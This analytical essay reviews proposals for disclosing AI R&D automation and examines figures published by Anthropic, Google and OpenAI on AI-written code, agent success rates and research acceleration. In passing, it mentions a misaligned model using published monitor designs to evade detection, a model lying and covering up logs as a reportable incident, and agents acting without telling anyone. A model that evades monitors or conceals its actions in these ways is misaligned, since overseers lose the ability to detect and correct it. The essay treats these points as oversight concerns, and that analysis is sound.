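Chan and colleagues say companies have relatively neglected three subjects: whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, how automation affects oversight, and how much automation is taking place. They want governments to develop channels for confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources and build the time-tracking software.

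The capital share seems the easiest of the four confidential candidates to make public, because companies already track the spending and publishing the percentage would reveal no techniques and little about strategy.

Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and they could change very little when it matters most. In the bottleneck formula, raising the share of work that AI does instantly from 80% to 95% lifts the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 20 times. Automating the last 5% removes the limit, yet it raises AI's share by only 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the earlier step.

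### A common scale for research work

Chan and colleagues warn that figures from different companies will not be comparable if each company defines its task categories differently. Epoch AI's taxonomy offers common categories by dividing AI research into six activities: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, a researcher with an idea for a new network architecture decides it is worth testing, designs an experiment, builds the code, runs it, analyses the results and communicates them to colleagues. OpenAI used the taxonomy in its September 2026 account of its research organisation. With separate figures for each activity, readers can see whether a company has automated "build" but still leaves "decide" to people.

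Epoch AI's Automation Levels describe how much of a piece of work AI does, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). The examples below illustrate the levels with one job, repairing a training run that has crashed. The examples are not Epoch AI's own, and the boundaries between the middle levels are approximate.

| Level | How the repair might happen |
|---|---|
| AL0 | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault without AI. |
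| AL1 | She asks a model what an error message means and does the rest herself. |
| AL2 | She works out the likely cause and has an agent write the code to test it. |
| AL3 | An agent investigates and proposes a repair, and she checks its work at each stage. |
| AL4 | She sets the goal and looks in occasionally while an agent finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run. |
| AL5 | Agents notice the crash, repair it and carry on without telling anyone. |

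Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and its two companion measures use these levels to describe the company's research as a whole. Any such total depends on how the company weights each task. Suppose agents complete 100 one-hour repairs at AL4 while a researcher spends 160 hours on a single project at AL1. AL4 work is then 99% of the total by number of tasks but 38% by hours. If a company publishes the percentage without the weighting, readers cannot tell which it means.

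### Models working inside the company

Unlike Chan and colleagues, who start from the research process, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues at MATS Research start from the models in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). They cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. This includes models the public can also use, because public access to an agent doesn't change the danger that it will corrupt the next model's training data.

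On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues ask developers to disclose how their internal models relate to public ones, how the internal models score on a few AI research benchmarks, and whether they are far ahead in areas such as hacking. Outsiders could then follow progress before release and trace which models helped to build which. But competitors could also learn of a new training run long before the product's release, and might move more chips to internal use if they learned that another company had done so. Charnock and colleagues would give details of model families to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. They also ask what share of internal inference runs on internally deployed models. Their definition of these includes released models that do privileged work, so a company would have to state how it had counted released models.

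Under usage, a developer would disclose the tasks it gives its models, whether they typically work for seconds, hours or days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These facts indicate how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed. Disclosing them could also reveal a workflow competitors want to copy, or draw unwelcome attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidential reporting cannot remove the risk of regulatory attention, but reply that companies benefit from finding dangerous uses early. That is true, though a company might still prefer to find them without involving a regulator.

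Disclosures about safety mitigations would cover the protections in place and how hard the company has tried to defeat them. Outside experts could then point out weaknesses, but attackers could find them too, and a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. Describing how a company trains its models to behave well generally reveals no particular weakness, but publishing the exact design of a monitor might, so they propose that companies share the design with trusted outsiders over secure channels and publish only a summary.

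Governance covers who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, how staff report problems and what the company does about worrying behaviour. Knowing who has access helps outsiders judge whether a few insiders control a very powerful system. However, a company that must publish what it finds may avoid examining its own practices closely. It could also cite a competitor's weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough.

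For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond;
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- what safety mitigations are in place;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review, and by what methods.

A company could answer all four without disclosing whether its research was speeding up. Only the last measures automation. The authors accept that the data might belong in private reports to regulators, because publishing it could expose gaps in oversight.

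They recommend reporting every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Reports tied to product releases would miss internal work that didn't contribute to a particular product. To limit the burden, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one when little had changed, while a major jump in capability would call for a full account. They acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a published record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since companies have commercial reasons to overstate or understate their figures.

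### Quarterly scores and work that nobody reviews

Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, also wants reports on a fixed schedule, but she would make more of them public. In October 2025, when she was an adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, she told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that companies should publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have a product to release. She doesn't expect benchmarks alone to provide a warning, because models soon reach the top of each one and researchers then write a harder one.

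Cotra is more interested in the fraction of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared codebase) that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A company where AI writes 70% of the changes and reviews most of those has gone further in removing people from the process than one where AI writes 90% and people review them all, even though its share of AI-written code is lower. Cotra thinks the most extreme acceleration would require AI to take over most review and management, because people could not keep up.

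She would also like companies to run trials on their own staff, giving a new tool to some teams before others and comparing their output. Outside trials have had mixed results. Mogensen and Stockton note in *Beyond benchmarks* that METR's 2025 trial found experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI. A later METR trial suggested that AI sped developers up, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Cotra considers faster discovery inside the companies the clearest evidence, though it would come very late.

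Her last request is that companies report their most worrying safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. This is the most awkward of her requests for companies. How quickly a company finds better algorithms is also sensitive, because reporting it attracts imitators if the rate is high and disappoints investors if it is low.

Cotra and Chan's team at GovAI disagree about how much confidential reporting can achieve. Chan's team suggests using industry-wide totals to protect individual companies, but Cotra doubts that totals would hide much with so few companies. She also doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the data fast enough, or persuade everyone else to act on it. She would rather let independent experts examine it, including sceptics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose change of mind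 would carry weight. Her argument is stronger for trends and totals than for the design of a monitor, because a few qualified reviewers can find a flaw in a monitor without revealing it to attackers.

In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues also prefer public disclosure. Their first recommendation is that companies voluntarily publish information on automation trends. This information falls into five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, skills specific to AI research, each company's own automation, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave.

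Fist and colleagues' category on companies' own automation includes some measures that the other lists lack. They ask how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed compared with experiments that people designed. Chips are scarce, so a company that gives many of them to AI's experiments is showing confidence in AI's judgement. The category also covers how often humans review each type of task, and how public and internal models differ on every metric. Their list is too broad, extending to the data used in training and how much each training method contributes to progress, and they set no reporting timetable or order of priority.

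### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A company could publish most of these figures without answering the largest question, which is whether AI helps research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and work out which quantities would determine whether it happens.

Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and greater efficiency also produces more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The model expresses these effects as three elasticities, each of which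 gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of efficiency on the flow of new improvements;
- b is the effect of AI capability on that flow;
- c is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

a + b × c > 1

If a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, all invented values, the total is 0.7. Doubling efficiency then produces about 1.6 times as many improvements, but the base they add to is twice as large, so the growth rate falls by 19%. If AI became twice as useful to researchers and b rose to 1.6, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by 7%. This condition also applies while people still do part of the work, unlike r, which measures the returns to research effort in a fully automated laboratory.

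Bottlenecks lower b. If every new idea needs a large experiment and the supply of chips is fixed, smarter agents add less and less. The same happens if agents can't judge which ideas to pursue and the company has no more people who can. Published figures for AI's share of research could keep rising while b fell.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the gains compound, ten more points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with about four times at 15%. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers,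 so it has the same weaknesses as staff opinion, and the 15% threshold depends on the model's assumptions. Because 9% is below the threshold, they conclude that the feedback is still too weak, but they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

They identify three gaps that companies could do most to fill:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories;
- how research spending divides among people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers;
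- how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

Among the 14 metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues, compute efficiency would supply the growth rate if companies calculated it for unreleased models, and the figures on computing power and capital share would supply much of the spending breakdown. None of the metrics directly measures the share of technical advances. That share is harder to measure because a company would have to decide what counts as an advance and how to divide the credit when a person chose the question and an agent found the answer.

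*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the length of the development cycle and how well each improvement carries over to the next model. Its model has a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A laboratory could pass 1 before any acceleration was visible, and it could also progress very quickly while staying below 1. Outsiders therefore have a strong reason to ask for the inputs to this number as well as the overall speed of progress.

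### A checklist for disclosures

Taken together, these proposals suggest that a good disclosure contains:

1. A definition of each figure, including the research activities and models it covers and whether it counts tasks, hours or money.
2. Earlier values on the same definition, with a new report at least every 90 days.
3. The method behind each figure and the name of anyone outside the company who checked it.
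4. The share of work that AI both did and reviewed, with the faults that emerged later.
5. The difference between the best internal model and the best public one.
6. Separate figures for safety research and capability research.
7. The growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the people and computing power behind it.
8. Serious incidents, and how the company detected them.
9. A list of what the company withheld from the public and who received it instead.

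## Shares of AI-written code and Anthropic's June 2026 essay

The simplest figure a developer can publish about AI R&D automation is the share of its code that AI writes. This figure scores poorly on the checklist above because companies rarely publish a full definition with it.

In October 2024, Google announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, put the share at around 30% in April 2025. The share had reached 50% by that fall, and Pichai put it at 75% in an April 2026 post, *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026).

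Anthropic's share started lower and rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, according to the June essay. All of these figures are self-reported.

### What the percentages count

A share depends on what the company counts as code and how it tells AI's work from a person's. For code completion, where a model suggests how a line might continue as someone types it, Google engineers have defined the share as

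accepted characters from AI suggestions / (those characters + manually typed characters)

A programmer who types 200 characters and accepts 600 suggested by AI has a share of 75%, and deleting the accepted text an hour later would not lower it. The formula fits less well when an agent writes whole files after a short instruction. Readers can't tell from Google's phrase "new code" whether the 25% and 75% figures both use this formula, or whether either does. If Google changed its definition as agents arrived, part of the rise comes from that change.

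Anthropic counts lines of code instead of characters, and includes only lines that staff merge into the production codebase. It then uses software to try to identify which of those lines Claude wrote.

Two figures for Claude's share of Anthropic's code have circulated since June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both report on the same essay. According to a note in the essay, the 80% is a measurement of production code, while "90% or more" is an estimate by Anthropic's leaders that also covers scripts and experimental code. Both figures can be right. For example, if staff merge 1,000 lines, 800 of them by Claude, and run another 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all by Claude, then Claude wrote 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

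Anthropic considers even its measured figure conservative, because the software misses some of Claude's lines and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other programs generate. If 50 of the 200 remaining lines in the example were Claude's and 100 came from such programs, people would have written 50 of the 1,000 merged lines.

Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are therefore not directly comparable. The units differ, and Google's figure covers a company that also runs a search engine and makes phones, so much of its code has little to do with AI research. The 75% also doesn't measure how much Google's models help to build their successors. Some staff at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, may use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

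### Anthropic's earlier studies of its staff

Anthropic had published data on its own use of Claude before the June essay. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December, combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. On average, staff said in August 2025 that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

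Besides collecting these answers, Anthropic measured output and found that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work.

Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey. About half of the respondents replied to open posts in internal channels. The rest replied to direct messages, which were sent to 207 people and had a 31% response rate. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, starts by asking for the respondent's name, which could discourage an employee from criticising the company's main product. It offers five broad bands, such as 20–40%, for the previous year's usage, so the 28% average also depends on the value Anthropic assigned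 to each band.

Claude Code transcripts record what happened in each session, so they don't depend on people's memory. Between February and August 2025, the longest unbroken run of actions in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Because of how Anthropic sampled the sessions, the data show how the mix of work changed but not how much work there was.

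Anthropic continued the series in February 2026 with *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic did not give the success rates themselves. In the June essay's own hardest category, open-ended problems, Claude succeeded at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, again with a Claude model as judge.

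### Eight times as much code

The best-known number in *When AI builds itself*, the eightfold rise in code per engineer, has a slightly unclear baseline. The introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, but the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, which is more precise. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began climbing in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and shrink the multiple.

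If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them without Claude, the same engineer now merges roughly 800. Claude's 80% share is 640 lines. The other 160, which Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude, exceed the engineer's entire 2024 output, though some of them are surely Claude's or machine-generated. Even so, most of Claude's code must be in addition to what engineers used to write, because they never wrote 640 lines a day. A high share of AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced.

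Extra code can still be worth having. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No company would have put someone on that job for that long, so it makes little sense to count the four years as time saved.

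Anthropic also reports that many of its staff, though not all, believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by June 2026. This opinion is not based on a blind comparison.

### The training-code task

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

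If the original code took an hour, Opus 4 would have cut that to 20 minutes, a skilled person to 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview to about 70 seconds.

Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. The multiple depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code for large training runs. Comparing models is more useful because they all start with the same code. The comparison is good evidence that Claude has improved very quickly at a narrow kind of research work, where someone else sets the goal and success is measured by speed. The figures are self-reported, and the essay gives neither the number of attempts nor the spread of results.

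### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can design experiments itself. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the fraction recovered of the gap between a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers:

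gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That second limitation matters a lot for AI R&D automation, since a developer gains little from a technique that works only on small models.

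The essay's evidence on judgement comes from real research sessions between January and March 2026. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude Code had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

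The selection favours the models, because every researcher in the sample had just made a mistake. As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real mix, so the essay does not show that Claude chooses research steps better than Anthropic's researchers do.

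The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, since every model faced the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, and each result has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way. The judge could also favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal", which seems about right.

### What outside studies find about code volume

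Code volume is growing almost everywhere. According to a note in Anthropic's essay, GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, went from about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026. Outside researchers have used records like these to find out how much finished work the extra code produces.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. In the study's data release (2026), they estimated that this increased output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. Both estimates are independent, but they mostly predate the agents of 2026.

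A company with a much higher share of AI-written code is a closer comparison to Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

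The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, neither significant at the 5% level. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

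The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. This suggests that staff did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

In a related estimate from the same data, lines changed per developer rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level, and pull requests to about 1.8 times. Anthropic's 8-fold figure also counts lines, which grew faster than pull requests here. A similar share of AI-written code can evidently accompany very different increases in volume. Anthropic's larger increase may partly reflect its stronger internal models. Being a young company may also help, since He and colleagues found that AI helped much more in repositories created since 2022 than in older ones. Claude's code may also be longer.

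Much of the burden fell on code review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not reverse merged changes at a higher rate, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on defects or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

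Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The essay doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

The volume figures also shrink between written code and finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub activity with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then followed both. The table gives the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

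| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The commits row shows the 180% increase in coding activity that news reports quote, and the last row shows the 30% rise in releases. Across four app marketplaces, the authors found more new apps but no increase in total use.

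They explain the decline by treating AI's output and human effort as complements, like nuts and bolts. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of production with equal weights, chosen only for illustration, the relation is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, A is the work that AI supplies and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling A raises Y to 1.21. Multiplying A by ten raises Y only to 1.26, and no amount of AI work can push it noticeably higher unless people do more too.

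These ratios may not hold inside an AI developer. The study covers mostly public code, while Anthropic writes much of its software for internal use. A research team also doesn't have ordinary software releases, because its product is a better model. Still, the evidence suggests that 8 times the code does not mean anything close to 8 times the research. Kwa's calculation of an uplift above 2 could still be right, but it assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, which these studies give reason to doubt. The essay doesn't give figures for completed experiments or for improvements that reached a final model, either of which would be more useful than another count of lines.

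### Other developers

There is less public evidence about other developers. Google's figure of 75% of new code being AI-generated covers the whole company, and there seems to be no public figure for Google DeepMind alone. Google has claimed that agents and engineers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called CEO Sundar Pichai's claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check".

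Google has partly disclosed how it divides its computing power, which outside researchers want to know. Pichai wrote that just over half of the company's machine-learning computing investment in 2026 should go to its cloud business. He did not say how the rest would be divided between training, experiments and internal agents, so outsiders can't tell how much research AI does. *Balancing AI tensions*, published by Google's software delivery research programme, DORA, analyses 1,110 survey comments that Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. The comments mostly mention generating code, finding information, reviewing code and testing. They show where engineers notice AI, but not what share of the work it does.

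The evidence found for Meta consists of targets, not published results. Semafor reported that the company was aiming for a share of AI-written code similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, and TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes formal AI-use targets in internal documents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, a figure that excludes any projects with lower shares.

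Outsiders can inspect some of the work directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. This independent count is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. The data also exclude the private code that companies use to build their frontier models.

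It is unclear whether xAI and the main Chinese developers publish comparable figures, so nothing follows about how far they have automated their research.

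## OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research organisation

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published a description of how its own research staff use AI agents. It draws on spending, running times, posts on an internal help channel and a sample of staff conversations with agents, so it covers far more of the research process than a figure for the share of code written by AI could. Fortune (2026) called the account "unusually granular", though all the figures in it are self-reported.

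OpenAI's post, *Research acceleration* (2026), was published under the company's name, with no individual author listed. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

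### The research-intern claim

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a livestream that the company might plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In the September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as an AI system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

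OpenAI both set this goal and judged that it had met it. The definition includes no success rate and no limit on human help, so an agent that finishes one in ten three-day tasks with frequent corrections arguably meets it, as does an agent that finishes nine in ten alone. The second agent would be much more useful to a laboratory. The text of the post gives a result for tasks of four to eight hours but none for tasks that last days, which are what make the claim striking.

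OpenAI says that people, not the intern, still choose the priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems.

### Spending, running time and experiments

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), who writes a weblog on software and AI, describes the chart as showing median use close to zero in February and around $150 in June, then climbing steeply from late July to roughly $600. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

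If he is right, part of the rise in spending may come from higher prices. A researcher who switches to a model that costs four times as much per token, and uses the same number of tokens as before, goes from spending $150 a day to $600 for the same amount of output, though the output may be better. OpenAI has not confirmed his guess, and on 7 August, while spending was still rising, it tightened the conditions for running Astra.

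OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, which would be equivalent to four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours each. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

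The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. A six-hour repair attempt counts the same whether or not it works, and a faster model doing the same work would lower the figure. The figure is also a ratio of totals for the whole organisation, so heavy users raise it. Someone at the 90th percentile spends nearly twelve times as much as the median researcher, so the typical researcher probably has far fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays running.

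In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over the period. The average can also rise when people who run few experiments stop running any. Suppose ten people run 100 experiments in a month, and five of them run only two each. If those five stop, the average per active experimenter rises from 10 to 18, although the total falls to 90. OpenAI does not quantify the rise in the text or say whether the experiments became smaller.

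OpenAI acknowledges that these counts establish little. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than the counts do, for the same reason as in the bottleneck formula. It reports a broad impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but gives no acceleration factor.

### What the agents work on

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six research activities and their subdivisions to classify the tokens its coding agents processed. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

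Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though. An agent might use 200 tokens to recommend dropping a line of research and 50,000 to write code that tests the alternative. Planning would then make up 0.4% of its output, even if the recommendation determined the next month's work. So the small share of planning tokens is weak evidence that people still make the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff about major decisions, which would be a better test.

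One of the more persuasive pieces of evidence comes from an internal help channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. The number of new threads a day fell in 2026, and OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

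The help channel records work that people used to do and no longer have to, while most of the post's other measures count work that agents have taken on, some of which nobody would have done without them. Researchers also had no reason to change their behaviour to influence the chart, since they were only looking for help. Better documentation could have caused some of the decline, and readers can't tell from the traffic whether the agents' answers were as good as a colleague's.

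### How OpenAI measured success

To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines each record, to assess whether the job had succeeded, whether a human had to intervene, and how long a person would have needed to do the job. The time estimate serves as the measure of difficulty. OpenAI dropped cases with uncertain outcomes and removed from the monthly chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

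Success generally rose over the seven months in several difficulty groups. Even so, in the last six months of the data, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Dropping uncertain cases can greatly change a success rate. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 20 fail and 40 have no clear outcome. The published rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the unclear cases failed, to 80%, if they all succeeded. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in work that is hardest to check, such as interpreting a surprising result, so the published rates may overrepresent tasks with a clear right answer. The rate can also change from month to month if the share of unclear cases changes.

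An AI system does the grading, as with Anthropic's success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures are complex to develop and validate, and calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

In the post, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The median researcher may therefore be someone who never chooses a research idea. The usage figures omit some of the agents' work, because staff change tools faster than OpenAI can track.

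### Ramez Naam's fifteen minutes

The best-known outside analysis of the success data is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that AI research is about to escape human control. According to Naam, agents working without human intervention completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. He estimates that the rate falls to 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and he found July's results similar to the average for the whole period.

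He compares this "80% horizon" with three much longer ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's benchmark of coding tasks, and a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, put frontier models at around 11 hours by July 2026. The last two figures are 16 and 44 times OpenAI's 15 minutes. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks or forecasts suggest.

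Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is much larger than that would explain. Differences in how task length is estimated could explain most of it. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes in a later essay that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI says only that its lengths are estimates of the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates were based on an experienced OpenAI engineer's speed, a 15-minute job there could be a 150-minute job on METR's scale, and the 16-fold gap would shrink to 1.6-fold.

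Benchmark runs also don't allow anyone to step in, whereas a researcher at OpenAI might give an agent a hint after ten minutes. That may turn an unaided success into an assisted one, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. Real requests can also be too vague to complete. If 10% of them are impossible for this reason, an agent that completes 88% of the rest scores 79% overall and misses the 80% threshold. On the other hand, researchers tend to delegate tasks they expect agents to complete, so the success rate for all research tasks would presumably be lower than the rate for delegated ones.

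Naam's point about July and OpenAI's statement that success rates generally rose can both be true, because the 80% horizon falls among the easiest tasks, where agents were already doing well. If success on four-hour tasks rose from 20% to 40%, the 80% horizon would not move. His measure is useful for estimating how long a researcher can leave an agent alone and expect a finished job, but it can miss rapid progress on long tasks.

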